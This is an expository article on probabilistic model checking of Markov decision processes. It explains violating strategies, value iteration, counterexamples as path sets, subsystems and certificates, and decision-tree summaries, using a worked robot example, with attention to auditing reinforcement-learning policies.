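# Violating strategies of Markov decision processes as decision trees, and their use in auditing learned policies

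## Random systems with choices, and what it means to violate a safety bound

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system that moves from state to state. At each step, something picks an action, and chance determines where that action leads. A rule for picking actions is called a strategy. Engineers use MDPs to check safety requirements such as "the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most 0.15". A strategy that pushes the probability above the limit is called a violating strategy, and it serves as a counterexample because it gives one concrete way the system can break the requirement. For a realistic system, the strategy may be a table with millions of rows, too many for anyone to read. Since 2015, computer scientists have summarised such tables as small decision trees that keep only the decisions that matter. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial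 and error, also produces strategies for MDPs, and an auditor might hope to use the same kind of tree to judge these learned policies.

Probabilistic model checking is the technique for checking such requirements. A user describes the system in a modelling language and writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a formal notation for what happens over time. An algorithm then determines whether the model meets the requirement. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove randomised algorithms correct and found this hard, particularly where several processes run at once. Others have since applied it to communication protocols, pacemakers, spacecraft designs and robots, with tools such as PRISM and Storm. Unlike testing, the calculation covers every possible run of the model, but its result is only as good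 as the probabilities written into the model.

### States, actions and strategies

*Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015), the source of the decision-tree summaries, defines an MDP as a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, the set Act(s) of actions available in each state s, a transition function δ, and an initial state ŝ. The transition function describes the system's randomness. If the system is in state s and the action is a, the next state is s′ with probability δ(s, a)(s′). This probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

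One example is a small robot whose position x is 0, 1 or 2. It starts at 0, and at each position it can go fast or slow. Every run ends either in a crash, which is the bad state, or in a safe stop.

| Position | Action | Moves on | Crashes | Ends safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | fast | to 1, with 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| x = 0 | slow | to 1, with 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| x = 1 | fast | to 2, with 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
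| x = 1 | slow | never | 0 | 1 |
| x = 2 | fast | never | 0 | 1 |
| x = 2 | slow | never | 0.2 | 0.8 |

At x = 2 the slow action is the dangerous one, as it would be if the robot had to clear a level crossing.

In general, a strategy σ may choose actions at random and may depend on the whole history of the run. Neither is needed to maximize the probability of reaching a given set of states, such as the crash states, because some strategy that always picks the same single action in the same state attains the maximum. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) notes that the same is true of the minimum. The robot has two actions at each of three positions, so only eight strategies need to be considered. A triple such as "fast, fast, slow" gives the actions at x = 0, 1 and 2 in that order.

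Once a strategy has fixed every choice, only chance is left. The purely random system that remains is the induced Markov chain, and its probability of moving from s to s′ is

P(s)(s′) = Σₐ σ(s)(a) · δ(s, a)(s′),

where σ(s)(a) is the probability that the strategy picks a in s. To find the probability of a path through the chain, one multiplies the probabilities of its steps. The reachability probability of the bad states is the total over all paths that lead to one. Under fast, fast, slow the robot can crash in two ways. It can move to 1 and crash there, with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, or it can get as far as 2 and crash there, with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. The sum is 0.21. The same sum for all eight strategies gives:

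| At x = 0 | At x = 1 | At x = 2 | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | fast | slow | 0.21 |
| fast | fast | fast | 0.20 |
| slow | fast | slow | 0.042 |
| slow | fast | fast | 0.04 |
| either | slow | either | 0 |

### The value of a state, and how to compute it

Listing strategies stops being practical very quickly, because a model with n states and two actions in each has 2ⁿ of them. Model checkers instead compute the value of each state, which is the highest probability of reaching the bad states that any strategy achieves from there. For the robot one can work backwards:

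- At x = 2, slow crashes with probability 0.2 and fast never does, so the value is 0.2.
- At x = 1, fast gives 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42 and slow gives 0, so the value is 0.42.
- At x = 0, fast gives 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21 and slow gives 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042, so the value is 0.21.

The maximising actions are fast, fast, slow, which is the top row of the table of strategies. (Anyone used to reinforcement learning should beware of the vocabulary here. The "optimal" strategy is the one that crashes most often.)

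Most models contain loops and so have no last position to start from. The usual method for them is value iteration. It begins with a first guess V that is 1 in the bad states and 0 everywhere else. In each round it replaces the guess in every other state by

V(s) := max over a in Act(s) of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Take the second round at x = 1. The first round has already put V at 0.2 for x = 2, while the crash state has V = 1 and the safe stop has V = 0. Fast then gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.42, slow gives 0, and the new guess is 0.42. The full calculation runs as follows:

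| Round | V at x = 0 | V at x = 1 | V at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.2 |

A fourth round changes nothing. After n rounds, V(s) is the highest probability of reaching a bad state within n steps, so it never decreases from one round to the next and never exceeds the highest probability with no step limit.

With loops, the numbers may keep rising forever, so it matters when the program stops. Suppose a system crashes with probability 0.0001 at each step and otherwise stays where it is. It will eventually crash with probability 1, but the first round of value iteration raises V only from 0 to 0.0001. A program that stops as soon as a round changes V by less than 0.001 would report 0.0001 as the answer. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues,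 2024) reports that until about a decade ago, value iteration in popular model checkers yielded only lower bounds and had no sound stopping rule. The remedy is to compute decreasing upper bounds as well, and to stop when the gap between the two bounds is small enough.

An upper estimate that is lowered in each round can get stuck above the true value. Suppose the robot has a third action at x = 1, wait, which leaves it where it is. The value at x = 1 is still 0.42, because waiting never causes a crash. But an upper estimate that starts at 1 stays at 1, because the wait action returns the old estimate in every round. Any number from 0.42 to 1 satisfies the update rule at x = 1, and the true value is the smallest of them. Sound algorithms therefore find end components, which are sets of states in which some strategy can keep the system forever, and treat them separately.

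Approximate answers also require us to define when a strategy is close to optimal. A strategy is ε-optimal if, from the initial state, it reaches the bad states with probability at least the value of that state minus ε. For the robot, choosing fast three times is 0.01-optimal, since it crashes with probability 0.20 and the value is 0.21.

### Why a single strategy refutes the bound

Suppose the robot's crash probability must be at most 0.15. In PRISM's notation, this requirement is `P<=0.15 [ F "crash" ]`, where F stands for "eventually". For a model with choices, the PRISM manual page *The P operator* defines such a property to mean that the probability meets the bound "for all possible policies/strategies". One strategy with a crash probability above 0.15 is therefore enough to refute it. Two such strategies are fast, fast, slow, at 0.21, and fast, fast, fast, at 0.20. Since some strategy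 always attains the value, the bound holds exactly when the value of the initial state is at most 0.15.

The bound has to hold for every strategy because in many applications the designer does not control the choices. Brázdil and colleagues give two examples in their 2015 paper: concurrent programs, where a scheduler determines which process moves next, and systems in open environments, which must respond to whatever inputs arrive. A guarantee that assumed a favourable scheduler would be worth little. In security, an opponent may make the choices, and a violating strategy is then an attack. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an early study that used an MDP to generate the best sequences of calls to a programming interface for working out somebody's PIN. When the designer does make the choices, as in building a controller, the task is to find one good strategy, and the existence of bad ones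 does not matter.

Refuting a bound is easier than proving it. Value iteration approaches the value from below, so it can refute a bound before the value is known. In the robot's case, the estimate at x = 0 is 0.20 after two rounds, which already exceeds the bound of 0.15. Proving a bound requires an upper estimate that holds for all strategies and does not exceed the bound. A violating strategy also does not have to be optimal. The robot's value exceeds its bound by 0.06, so every ε-optimal strategy with ε below 0.06 is a counterexample too, which may allow us to choose one that is simpler to describe.

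### How reinforcement learning arrives at a policy

Unlike model checking, reinforcement learning usually has to work without known probabilities. Its central aim, according to Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, is to learn from noisy samples a policy that approximately maximises long-term reward, without an accurate description of the environment. The learning program observes the current state, picks an action, receives a number as reward or penalty, and observes the next state. It repeats this many times and shifts its policy towards actions that tend to lead to higher total reward. The total usually discounts later rewards, as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86. Some algorithms first estimate the transition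 probabilities and then plan as if the estimates were exact, while others adjust the policy, or their estimates of future reward, directly from the samples. The learned policy is typically a deep neural network, and Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, see the lack of rigorous guarantees about its behaviour as a major barrier to using it.

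This procedure does not include a bound on the probability of a bad state. A designer can penalise the bad state, but the penalty that corresponds to "at most 0.15" depends on probabilities that nobody has written down. Suppose the robot earns one point for each fast move and loses two points for a crash, with no discounting. Going fast at x = 1 is then worth 1 − 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.3 points on average, compared with 0 for going slow. The best policy is to go fast everywhere, and it crashes with probability 0.20. If the robot loses three points for a crash instead, going fast at x = 1 is worth −0.1, so the best policy slows down there and never crashes. Training could find the best policy in both cases, but only the second policy would meet the bound.

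A less artificial case is the ordering of blood platelets, which expire within about five days. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a policy that was penalized five times as heavily for shortage as for waste. These penalties make shortage the worse mistake but don't specify how often the blood bank will run out. Gross had to compute that from the trained policy afterwards, and found a 2.9% chance of running out within 200 steps.

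### Two questions about one bound

Suppose that training under some other reward has given the robot a policy that plays slow, fast, fast. This robot can crash only at x = 1, which it reaches with probability 0.1 and where it crashes with probability 0.4. At x = 2 it goes fast and is safe. Its crash probability is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, well below the bound of 0.15.

So the bound fails for the MDP and holds for the learned policy, and there is no contradiction in this. Two different questions are in play:

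- Can any strategy violate the bound? This is a question about the MDP, and the answer is yes, since fast, fast, slow crashes with probability 0.21.
- Does this policy violate the bound? This is a question about one induced Markov chain, and the answer is no.

The two can come apart just as widely in a model built from real data. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, analysed a benchmark of sepsis treatment with 717 states, derived from about 17,000 patient records. Over all possible treatment policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. The one policy that Gross trained achieves 0.8751. A requirement that at least 80% of patients survive would therefore fail for the model and hold for the trained policy. (That this policy reaches the maximum is not much of a surprise, as its training began by imitating an optimal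 strategy that the model checker had supplied.)

If no strategy violates the bound, then no learned policy that acts within the model does either, and the audit of that bound is complete. If the learned policy violates the bound, it is itself a violating strategy. But if some strategy violates the bound, the learned policy may or may not violate it, and this is the case in which an auditor would receive a counterexample.

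The counterexample is still relevant to the policy. The violating strategy (fast, fast, slow) and the learned policy (slow, fast, fast) both choose fast at x = 1, where it crashes with probability 0.4. The learned policy is safe enough only because it seldom reaches x = 1. Changing its decision at x = 0 from slow to fast raises its crash probability from 0.04 to 0.20. An auditor who knew only that the policy passes, at 0.04, would not know that this one change is enough to break the bound. The violating strategy should not be read as a description of the policy, though, because the two differ at two of the three positions.

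Exact answers to both questions require the transition probabilities. With only a simulator or the physical system, an auditor can still run the learned policy many times and estimate how often it crashes, with a small chance that the estimate is badly off. Sampling helps much less with the question about all strategies, because most of the sampling methods that Brázdil and colleagues review in their 2024 paper try particular strategies and so give only a lower bound on the maximum. Such a method can find a violation, but if it finds none, it may have missed a worse strategy.

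## Forms of counterexample: sets of paths, parts of the model, and strategies

In a system without randomness, a single error trace (a recorded run that ends in a bad state) refutes the requirement that the system never enter such a state. Refuting an upper bound on a probability takes more evidence. Under the strategy fast, fast, slow, the robot's run through positions 0, 1 and 2 into a crash has probability 0.01. The total probability of a crash is therefore at least 0.01, which is compatible with a bound of 0.15. A counterexample to that bound must show that the total probability exceeds 0.15. Researchers have proposed several forms of counterexample: sets of paths, parts of the model, vectors of numbers, sets of program commands, and the violating strategy itself.

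### Sets of probable paths

Han, Katoen and Damman (2009), in *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking*, collect paths through a Markov chain until their probabilities add up to more than the bound. Each path stops at its first bad state, so no path is the beginning of another, and adding the probabilities counts no run twice. Many sets may exceed the bound, so Han and colleagues look for one with as few paths as possible and, among sets of that size, the one with the highest total probability.

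That set consists of the k most probable paths, where k is the smallest number that suffices. If it left out a path more probable than one it contains, swapping the two would raise the total. To find these paths, Han and colleagues give each transition with probability P the length −log P. Adding lengths along a path then corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable path is the shortest. With natural logarithms, the robot's path 0, 1, crash has length 0.693 + 0.916 = 1.609, and the path through position 2 has length 0.693 + 2.303 + 1.609 = 4.605. Standard algorithms can list the paths of a graph in order of increasing length. Because k is unknown in advance, the algorithm must generate paths one at a time and stop when their total probability exceeds the bound. For the robot, it stops after one path, because 0, 1, crash has probability 0.20 and the bound is 0.15. With a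 bound of 0.205, it would need both paths.

A violated bound of the form "at most p" always has a finite counterexample of this kind, but the number of paths can be enormous. For the system from the previous section, which crashes with probability 0.0001 at each step and otherwise stays where it is, refuting a bound of 0.5 takes 6,932 paths. They differ only in how long the system stays in place before it crashes.

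Han and colleagues found the same effect in a protocol for electing a leader. Each of N processes in a ring picks a random number from 1 to K, and the process with the highest number that nobody else picked becomes the leader. If no process picked a unique number, all of them pick again. As a test, the researchers generated counterexamples to an upper bound on the probability that the protocol ever elects a leader, and with four processes these ran to millions of paths. For N = 4 and K = 8, their formulas give 8⁴ = 4,096 equally likely ways to pick, of which 3,920 produce a leader and 176 do not, so there are 176 × 3,920 = 689,920 ways to elect a leader in the second round. A counterexample to a bound of 0.99 needs all 3,920 first-round paths and about 553,000 second-round paths, each of which has a probability of about 0.00000006, so no single path in the list is worth reading.

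They write the paths as a regular expression, in which a star means "any number of repetitions". The waiting system becomes "stay\*, crash", and summing a geometric series gives its probability, 0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1. For the leader election, the expression still has K^N + 4 symbols, or 4,100 in the example, because it lists every way to pick. Merging states that behave alike shrinks it to six symbols for any N and K. The technique also worked well on a small model of Crowds, a protocol that hides who is browsing a website by passing requests around a group. The expression there amounts to "any number of honest members, a dishonest one, any number of honest members, a dishonest one", with a total probability of 0.274, and gives a usable account of how a user loses anonymity. The technique works when the many paths come from loops, and helps less when they come from many different states.

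### Evidence has to fix the choices

The path search needs a Markov chain, and the robot's model becomes one only when a strategy fixes the robot's actions. Without a fixed strategy, the sum of the path probabilities may not be the crash probability of any strategy. The robot can get from 0 to 1 to a crash by going fast at both positions, with probability 0.20, or by going slow at 0 and fast at 1, with probability 0.04. These add up to 0.24, although no strategy crashes with probability above 0.21. The total is too high because it combines paths that need different actions at x = 0, and no strategy can go both fast and slow there in the same run.

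A counterexample for an MDP therefore has two parts, a set of choices and proof that these choices lead to a bad state too often. Han and colleagues take the choices from the model checker. When the maximum probability of reaching a bad state exceeds the bound, the checker can also supply a strategy that violates the bound, and the path search then runs on the Markov chain induced by that strategy. A learned policy also fixes the choices, so if it violates the bound, the same search will list its most probable paths to a bad state.

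### Witnessing subsystems

A counterexample can also be a part of the model instead of a list of runs. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) forms a subsystem by deleting states and redirecting every transition into a deleted state to a safe end. The paper deals with reaching a desirable goal, but the mathematics is the same for a bad state. Redirection can only lower the probability of reaching the bad state, so if that probability still exceeds the bound in the subsystem, it also does in the full model. Such a subsystem is called a witnessing subsystem. Loops don't make it larger. For the waiting system, it needs only one state and the crash, while the path method needed 6,932 paths.

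In the robot example, deleting position 2 means that the move from 1 to 2, which has probability 0.1, leads to a safe end instead. The crash probability falls from 0.21 to 0.20, which is still above 0.15. Without position 1, the robot could not crash, so positions 0 and 1 form the smallest witnessing subsystem.

Funke and colleagues proved that finding the smallest one is NP-complete even for Markov chains without loops or choices, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case. The problem is easy if the chain is a tree.

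Exact methods use mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver minimises a linear expression under linear constraints and some variables must be whole numbers. Funke and colleagues restate an earlier program by Ralf Wimmer and others. It has a variable σ(s, a) for each state and action, which is 1 if the subsystem keeps action a in state s and 0 otherwise, and a variable z(s) for the probability of reaching the bad state from s. Writing b(s, a) for the probability that action a leads straight to the bad state, the solver minimises the sum of all σ(s, a) subject to

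- z(s) ≤ 1 − σ(s, a) + b(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · z(s′), for every state s and action a, summed over the other next states s′;
- z(s) ≤ Σₐ σ(s, a), for every state s;
- z(ŝ) ≥ λ, for the initial state ŝ, with λ just above the bound.

If the subsystem keeps an action, the top constraint limits z(s) to the value that action can achieve. If it drops the action, the extra 1 stops the constraint from restricting z(s). A state that keeps no action has z(s) = 0 and is left out of the subsystem. The solver therefore chooses the actions and the states together. For the robot, it sets σ to 1 for fast at position 0 and fast at position 1. This gives z = 0.2 at position 0 and z = 0.4 at position 1, with a minimum objective value of 2.

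Finding a smallest subsystem can take a long time. In experiments by Funke and colleagues, the exact programs for the maximum probability did not finish within 30 minutes even on a 528-state model of a consensus protocol. Heuristics that look for a small subsystem, but not necessarily the smallest, took less than five minutes on every MDP tested.

### A vector that a machine can check

A witnessing subsystem is itself a model, and Funke and colleagues point out that confirming its probability is as hard as the original problem, so the subsystem is of little use to someone who distrusts the model checker. Funke and colleagues therefore connect subsystems to certificates, which are data that let a simple program confirm a result without repeating the calculation. The certificates are based on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about when a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

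To show that some strategy exceeds a bound, the certificate gives a number y(s, a) ≥ 0 for each state and action. One can read it as the expected number of times that a run visits s and takes a there. The checker tests two things:

- For each state, the visits do not exceed the arrivals. The arrivals are the sum of y(s′, a′) · δ(s′, a′)(s) over all states s′ and actions a′, plus 1 if s is the initial state.
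- The sum of y(s, a) · b(s, a) over all states and actions exceeds the bound.

For the robot under fast, fast, slow the vector is 1, 0.5 and 0.05, with zeros for all other actions.

| Position and action | Expected visits | Arrivals | Crashes at once | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, fast | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, fast | 0.5 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| x = 2, slow | 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

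The contributions add up to 0.21, which exceeds 0.15. The vector also gives the strategy, which takes the actions with positive entries. The faulty sum of 0.24 would fail this test because it requires two visits to x = 0, one with fast and one with slow, when only one arrival is available.

If we change the last entry from 0.05 to 0, the vector still passes, with a total of 0.20. Its positive entries are at positions 0 and 1, which again form the smallest subsystem. Funke and colleagues proved that the positive entries of any such certificate mark out a witnessing subsystem, and that a corner of the set of certificates, if it has as many zeros as possible, gives a smallest subsystem together with exactly one action for each of its states. We can therefore look for a small subsystem by looking for a certificate with many zeros.

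Their heuristic does this search with ordinary linear programs, which are much easier to solve because no variable has to be a whole number. It first minimises the plain sum of the entries. It then minimises a weighted sum in which each entry's weight is 1 divided by its previous value, so that small entries get large weights, and repeats this a few times. For the robot with a threshold of 0.15, minimising the plain sum gives the entries 0.714, 0.357 and 0.036 and keeps all three positions. The weights for the next round are 1.4, 2.8 and 28. Position 2's weight is now too large for the little it contributes, so the solver drops it and returns 0.75, 0.375 and 0.

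*SWITSS* (Jantsch, Harder and colleagues, 2020) implements these methods in a tool that reads PRISM models, computes small subsystems, draws them and checks the certificates. On a model of a data channel with 66,720 states, five rounds of the heuristic took at most about nine minutes. The heuristic did well on instances small enough to compare, but the exact method timed out on all the larger models, so nobody knows how far the heuristic's results on those models are from the smallest possible. *Minimal witnesses for probabilistic timed automata* (Jantsch, Funke and Baier, 2020) extended the approach to systems with real-valued clocks, which have uncountably many states, using a finite model that groups equivalent states.

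SWITSS lets the user set a tolerance when checking a vector, because solvers work with rounded numbers and the vector may violate an inequality by a tiny amount. A vector that passes only with a tolerance is good evidence but not quite a proof.

### Sets of program commands

People who build these models do not write down states. In PRISM they write commands, each with a condition and a random effect. If we let x = 3 stand for a crash and x = 4 for a safe stop, then going fast at position 1 is

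`[fast] x=1 -> 0.4:(x'=3) + 0.1:(x'=2) + 0.5:(x'=4);`

One command may cover thousands of states, so a small set of commands can describe a large part of the model. Wimmer and others proposed minimising the number of commands instead of states. Jantsch and colleagues built a general version into SWITSS, in which the user attaches labels to states and the tool keeps as few labels as possible. Minimising labels can conflict with minimising states. In one of their examples, the subsystem with the fewest labels has one more state than the smallest subsystem. If the robot's program has a separate command for each position and action, two of the six commands are enough, namely fast at 0 and fast at 1.

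This form points a programmer to the lines of code where a repair would have to happen, but it may leave the choices between commands unresolved. Brázdil and colleagues objected in 2015 that a set of commands does not represent the decisions that lead to the error, and that such a counterexample does not always exist. Suppose the robot's program has just one command for fast and one for slow, with probabilities that depend on x. Only fast, fast, slow violates a bound of 0.205, so the counterexample needs both commands. Those two commands are the whole program, so the counterexample does not show that the robot must go slow only at position 2 to violate the bound.

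### Certificates for models in which the system can stall

Farkas certificates require every strategy to eventually bring the system to the bad state or a safe end. The robot with the extra wait action at x = 1 does not meet this requirement, because it can wait forever. One can transform such a model first, but then the certificate is about the transformed model. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) introduced certificates that work for every finite MDP without this transformation.

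To show that the maximum probability is at least some number, their certificate can include a strategy, a claimed probability for each state and a rank for each state. For the robot it looks like this:

| Position | Strategy | Claimed probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | fast | 0.21 | 2 |
| x = 1 | fast | 0.42 | 1 |
| x = 2 | slow | 0.2 | 1 |

The checker tests each state separately. The claimed probability must not exceed the average of the claims for the next states, where a crash counts as 1 and a safe stop as 0. At x = 1 this average is 0.42, as in value iteration, so the claim passes. The rank must be at least one more than the lowest rank among the possible next states, where a crash has rank 0. Every state with a positive claim must also have a finite rank.

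The ranks rule out strategies that never reach a crash. Suppose the claim is that waiting at x = 1 leads to a crash with probability 1. Waiting keeps the system at x = 1, so the average over the next states equals the claimed probability, and the false claim passes the test on probabilities. But the rank of x = 1 would have to be at least one more than itself. Only an infinite rank satisfies this, and a state with a positive claimed probability must have a finite rank.

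Chatterjee and colleagues observe that for any valid lower bound on a maximum probability, some strategy achieves at least that bound. Their certificate can omit the strategy to save space, because the reader can recover it from the claimed probabilities. At x = 0, for instance, fast is the only action that supports the claim of 0.21. A proof that a bound holds instead requires the claimed probability to be at least the average for every available action, and it needs no strategy or rank.

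They wrote a checker in exact arithmetic and proved its method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. They used Storm to produce the certificates, and solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. The checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to a million. Producing the certificates was harder and usually timed out above ten million states. Ordinary rounding also spoiled many certificates, which supports the warning about tolerances. Nobody has verified the step that turns a PRISM program into an MDP, so an error there would go unnoticed.

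More recent work covers a wider range of requirements. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) deals with several requirements at once, including ones on infinite runs, such as returning to a charging station again and again. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) addresses certificates for strategies in two-player games that involve chance. The certificates in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) can establish that a policy meets a requirement with probability 1, but not that it violates one.

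### The strategy as an explanation

A certificate does not have to be readable. For a model with a million states, it can contain a million claims and a million ranks, and a program can confirm them all in half a minute without anybody learning why the system fails. A person can use an explanation such as "Go fast until you are past position 1", but it proves nothing until somebody has computed the resulting probability. The half-million paths of the leader election are hard both to check and to read.

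Brázdil and colleagues proposed explaining an error by presenting the violating strategy itself in a compact form. They argued that for debugging, a simple strategy that reaches the error slightly less often than the optimal one is more useful than a huge description of the optimal one. They thought the existing alternatives fell short as explanations in different ways.

They complain that subsystems do not focus on the decisions. The robot's subsystem consists of positions 0 and 1, which does not show that the trouble comes from going fast there. Later work on certificates partly addresses this complaint, since a smallest subsystem now comes with one action per state. But the result is a list with ten thousand entries for a subsystem of ten thousand states, and nothing in it connects the entries to the variables the modeller thinks in.

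Binary decision diagrams were the usual way to compress a strategy. Such a diagram stores a function as a graph of yes-or-no tests on single bits, always in the same order. Brázdil and colleagues had three objections:

- Tests on bits are hard to read. If x runs from 0 to 7, the condition "x is at least 5" becomes "the first bit is 1, and the second or the third bit is 1 as well".
- The size depends heavily on the order of the variables, and a good order is notoriously difficult to find. Even the compressed diagram is often too large to understand.
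- A diagram stores every decision exactly. It has no way to neglect a state that the strategy almost never visits in favour of one that it visits on most runs that end in the error.

They chose decision trees instead, because a tree can test "x ≥ 5" in one step and can get unimportant decisions wrong if that makes it smaller. A tree with one test describes the robot's optimal strategy: go fast if x ≤ 1, otherwise go slow. Going fast three times also breaks the bound, so the rule "always go fast" is enough.

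A strategy chosen as an explanation can also have a certificate, because the fixed-point format accepts any strategy, but a different strategy needs new claims. The claims 0.21, 0.42 and 0.2 are for "fast, fast, slow". They fail the test for "always go fast", which never crashes at position 2. The correct claims for "always go fast" are 0.20, 0.40 and 0, with ranks 2, 1 and infinity. These pass the test, and 0.20 is still above 0.15.

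## Finding a violating strategy and measuring which decisions matter

Computing the values of an MDP also yields a violating strategy, if there is one. In each round, value iteration computes a value V(s, a) for every action a in a state s and keeps the largest as the new V(s). The strategy takes an action with the highest V(s, a). After two rounds on the robot, the estimates at x = 0 are 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for fast and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for slow. The resulting strategy is fast, fast, slow, which is already optimal, although the estimate at x = 0 has not yet reached 0.21.

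Brázdil and colleagues proved in 2015 that this recipe gives an ε-optimal strategy under three conditions:

- No V(s, a) exceeds the true value of taking a in s.
- At the initial state, the estimate is at most ε below the value.
- No V(s, a) exceeds the average of V over the next states.

The last condition, which is the test that fixed-point certificates apply to claimed probabilities, ensures that each estimate is supported by the estimates one step later. The result needs an extra condition if the model has end components, which are sets of states where a strategy can keep the system forever.

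### Exploring only part of the model

Ordinary value iteration updates every state in every round, so the whole model has to fit in memory. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, avoided this by adapting bounded real-time dynamic programming (BRTDP), a method from automated planning. BRTDP keeps a lower estimate L(s, a) and an upper estimate U(s, a) for each action. At the start L is 0 and U is 1, except that L is 1 in the bad states and U is 0 in the safe ends. The program then repeats these steps:

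1. Simulate a run from the initial state, always taking an action with the highest U, until the run reaches a bad state or a safe end.
2. Go back along the run from its last step to its first. For each action taken, replace L and U by their averages over the next states.
3. Stop if the highest U and the highest L at the initial state differ by less than ε.

Three runs of the robot might go as follows.

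| Run | Lower estimate at x = 0 | Upper estimate at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| fast at 0, fast at 1, crash | 0.20 | 1 |
| slow at 0, safe stop | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| fast at 0, slow at 1, safe stop | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The first run refutes the bound of 0.15. After the third, the value must lie between 0.20 and 0.25, which is precise enough for a user who asked for ε = 0.06. The program gets this far without visiting position 2, because the robot moves from 1 to 2 with probability only 0.1, so even a certain crash there would add little to the value.

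Taking the action with the highest upper estimate focuses the computation on actions that can still change the answer. Either the action is dangerous, or trying it lowers its upper estimate and the program switches to another action.

The simulation can draw the next state according to its probability or go to the one with the widest gap between the estimates, which helps when the important states are hard to reach by chance. On one version of a mutual exclusion protocol with 17.7 million states, Brázdil and colleagues report 158.5 seconds for PRISM's value iteration, 67 seconds for BRTDP with random next states and 2.4 seconds for BRTDP guided by the gap. Over their four benchmark models, BRTDP visited about a thousandth of the states on average.

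The resulting strategies are smaller too, because they leave out states that the search never met. The 2015 paper by Brázdil and colleagues gives the number of states for which each method's strategy lists a decision:

| Model | States | Value iteration | BRTDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire (devices on a cable agree on a leader) | 481,136 | 479,834 | 766 |
| zeroconf (devices choose network addresses) | 89,586 | 60,463 | 1,630 |
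| mer (two users share two resources) | 1,773,664 | out of memory | 1,887 |
| mer, enlarged | about 10¹³ | out of memory | 1,894 |
| investor (trading shares) | 35,893 | 28,151 | 21,931 |

BRTDP saved little on the investor model. In their 2024 revision of the method, Brázdil and colleagues say that the benefit depends heavily on a model's structure, and that the program has to explore practically all of some models.

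End components are a problem for BRTDP too. If the robot can wait at x = 1, the upper estimate for waiting stays at 1, so the simulation keeps selecting that action and the run never ends. BRTDP therefore interrupts long runs, looks for end components among the states seen so far, and merges each one into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. At x = 1, those actions are fast and slow.

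The 2014 paper also has a version for systems with unknown probabilities, which replaces the exact averages with averages over many samples. In the revision, Brázdil and colleagues found an error in the proof for this version and showed that the program might never follow an ε-optimal strategy. Copying what the program does is therefore not a reliable way to obtain a violating strategy when the probabilities are unknown.

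### Leaving ties open

After the three runs in the example, the lower estimates at position 2 are still 0 for both actions, so the 2015 method keeps both. It produces a liberal strategy, which allows a set of actions in each state and picks among them uniformly at random. For the robot, this strategy allows only fast at positions 0 and 1, and both actions at position 2. The robot then crashes with probability 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.205, which violates the bound.

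Ties also occur between equally dangerous actions, and they can make the tree smaller. Suppose both actions at position 2 crashed with probability 0.2. An ordinary strategy has to list one of them, and if it lists slow, the tree needs a test on x to separate position 2 from the other two. The liberal strategy allows both actions, so the tree can choose fast everywhere. Brázdil and colleagues mention another use for liberal strategies, in methods that check a simplified model and refine it whenever a counterexample is spurious. A liberal counterexample represents many strategies, so the method can rule them all out in one step.

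A liberal strategy can also reach more states than an ordinary one, so the tree may have to cover decisions in those extra states.

### When every action is best and nothing happens

A tree that fixes an arbitrary choice among the actions a liberal strategy allows in each state may never reach the target. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) show this in *dtControl 2+ε*, a tool that turns strategies into small trees, using an example with two states, s and t, and a target. From s, left leads to the target and right leads to t. From t, right leads to the target and left leads back to s, so a tree that always goes right from s and left from t moves between the two states forever.

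Every action here has value 1, because the system can still reach the target with certainty after any move. But a strategy that goes right in s and left in t moves back and forth forever and reaches the target with probability 0, even though each decision is optimal by itself. Always going right works, and so does always going left. Choosing at random also works, because each step then has an even chance of hitting the target.

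With approximate values, even a random choice among the best actions can fail. Suppose that, for the robot that can wait at x = 1, the estimate is 0.42 for waiting and 0.41 for going fast, because the program has not yet updated the second number. These estimates satisfy the three conditions. The estimate for waiting does so because it depends on the estimate for x = 1, which is also 0.42. A robot following the recipe then waits forever and never crashes.

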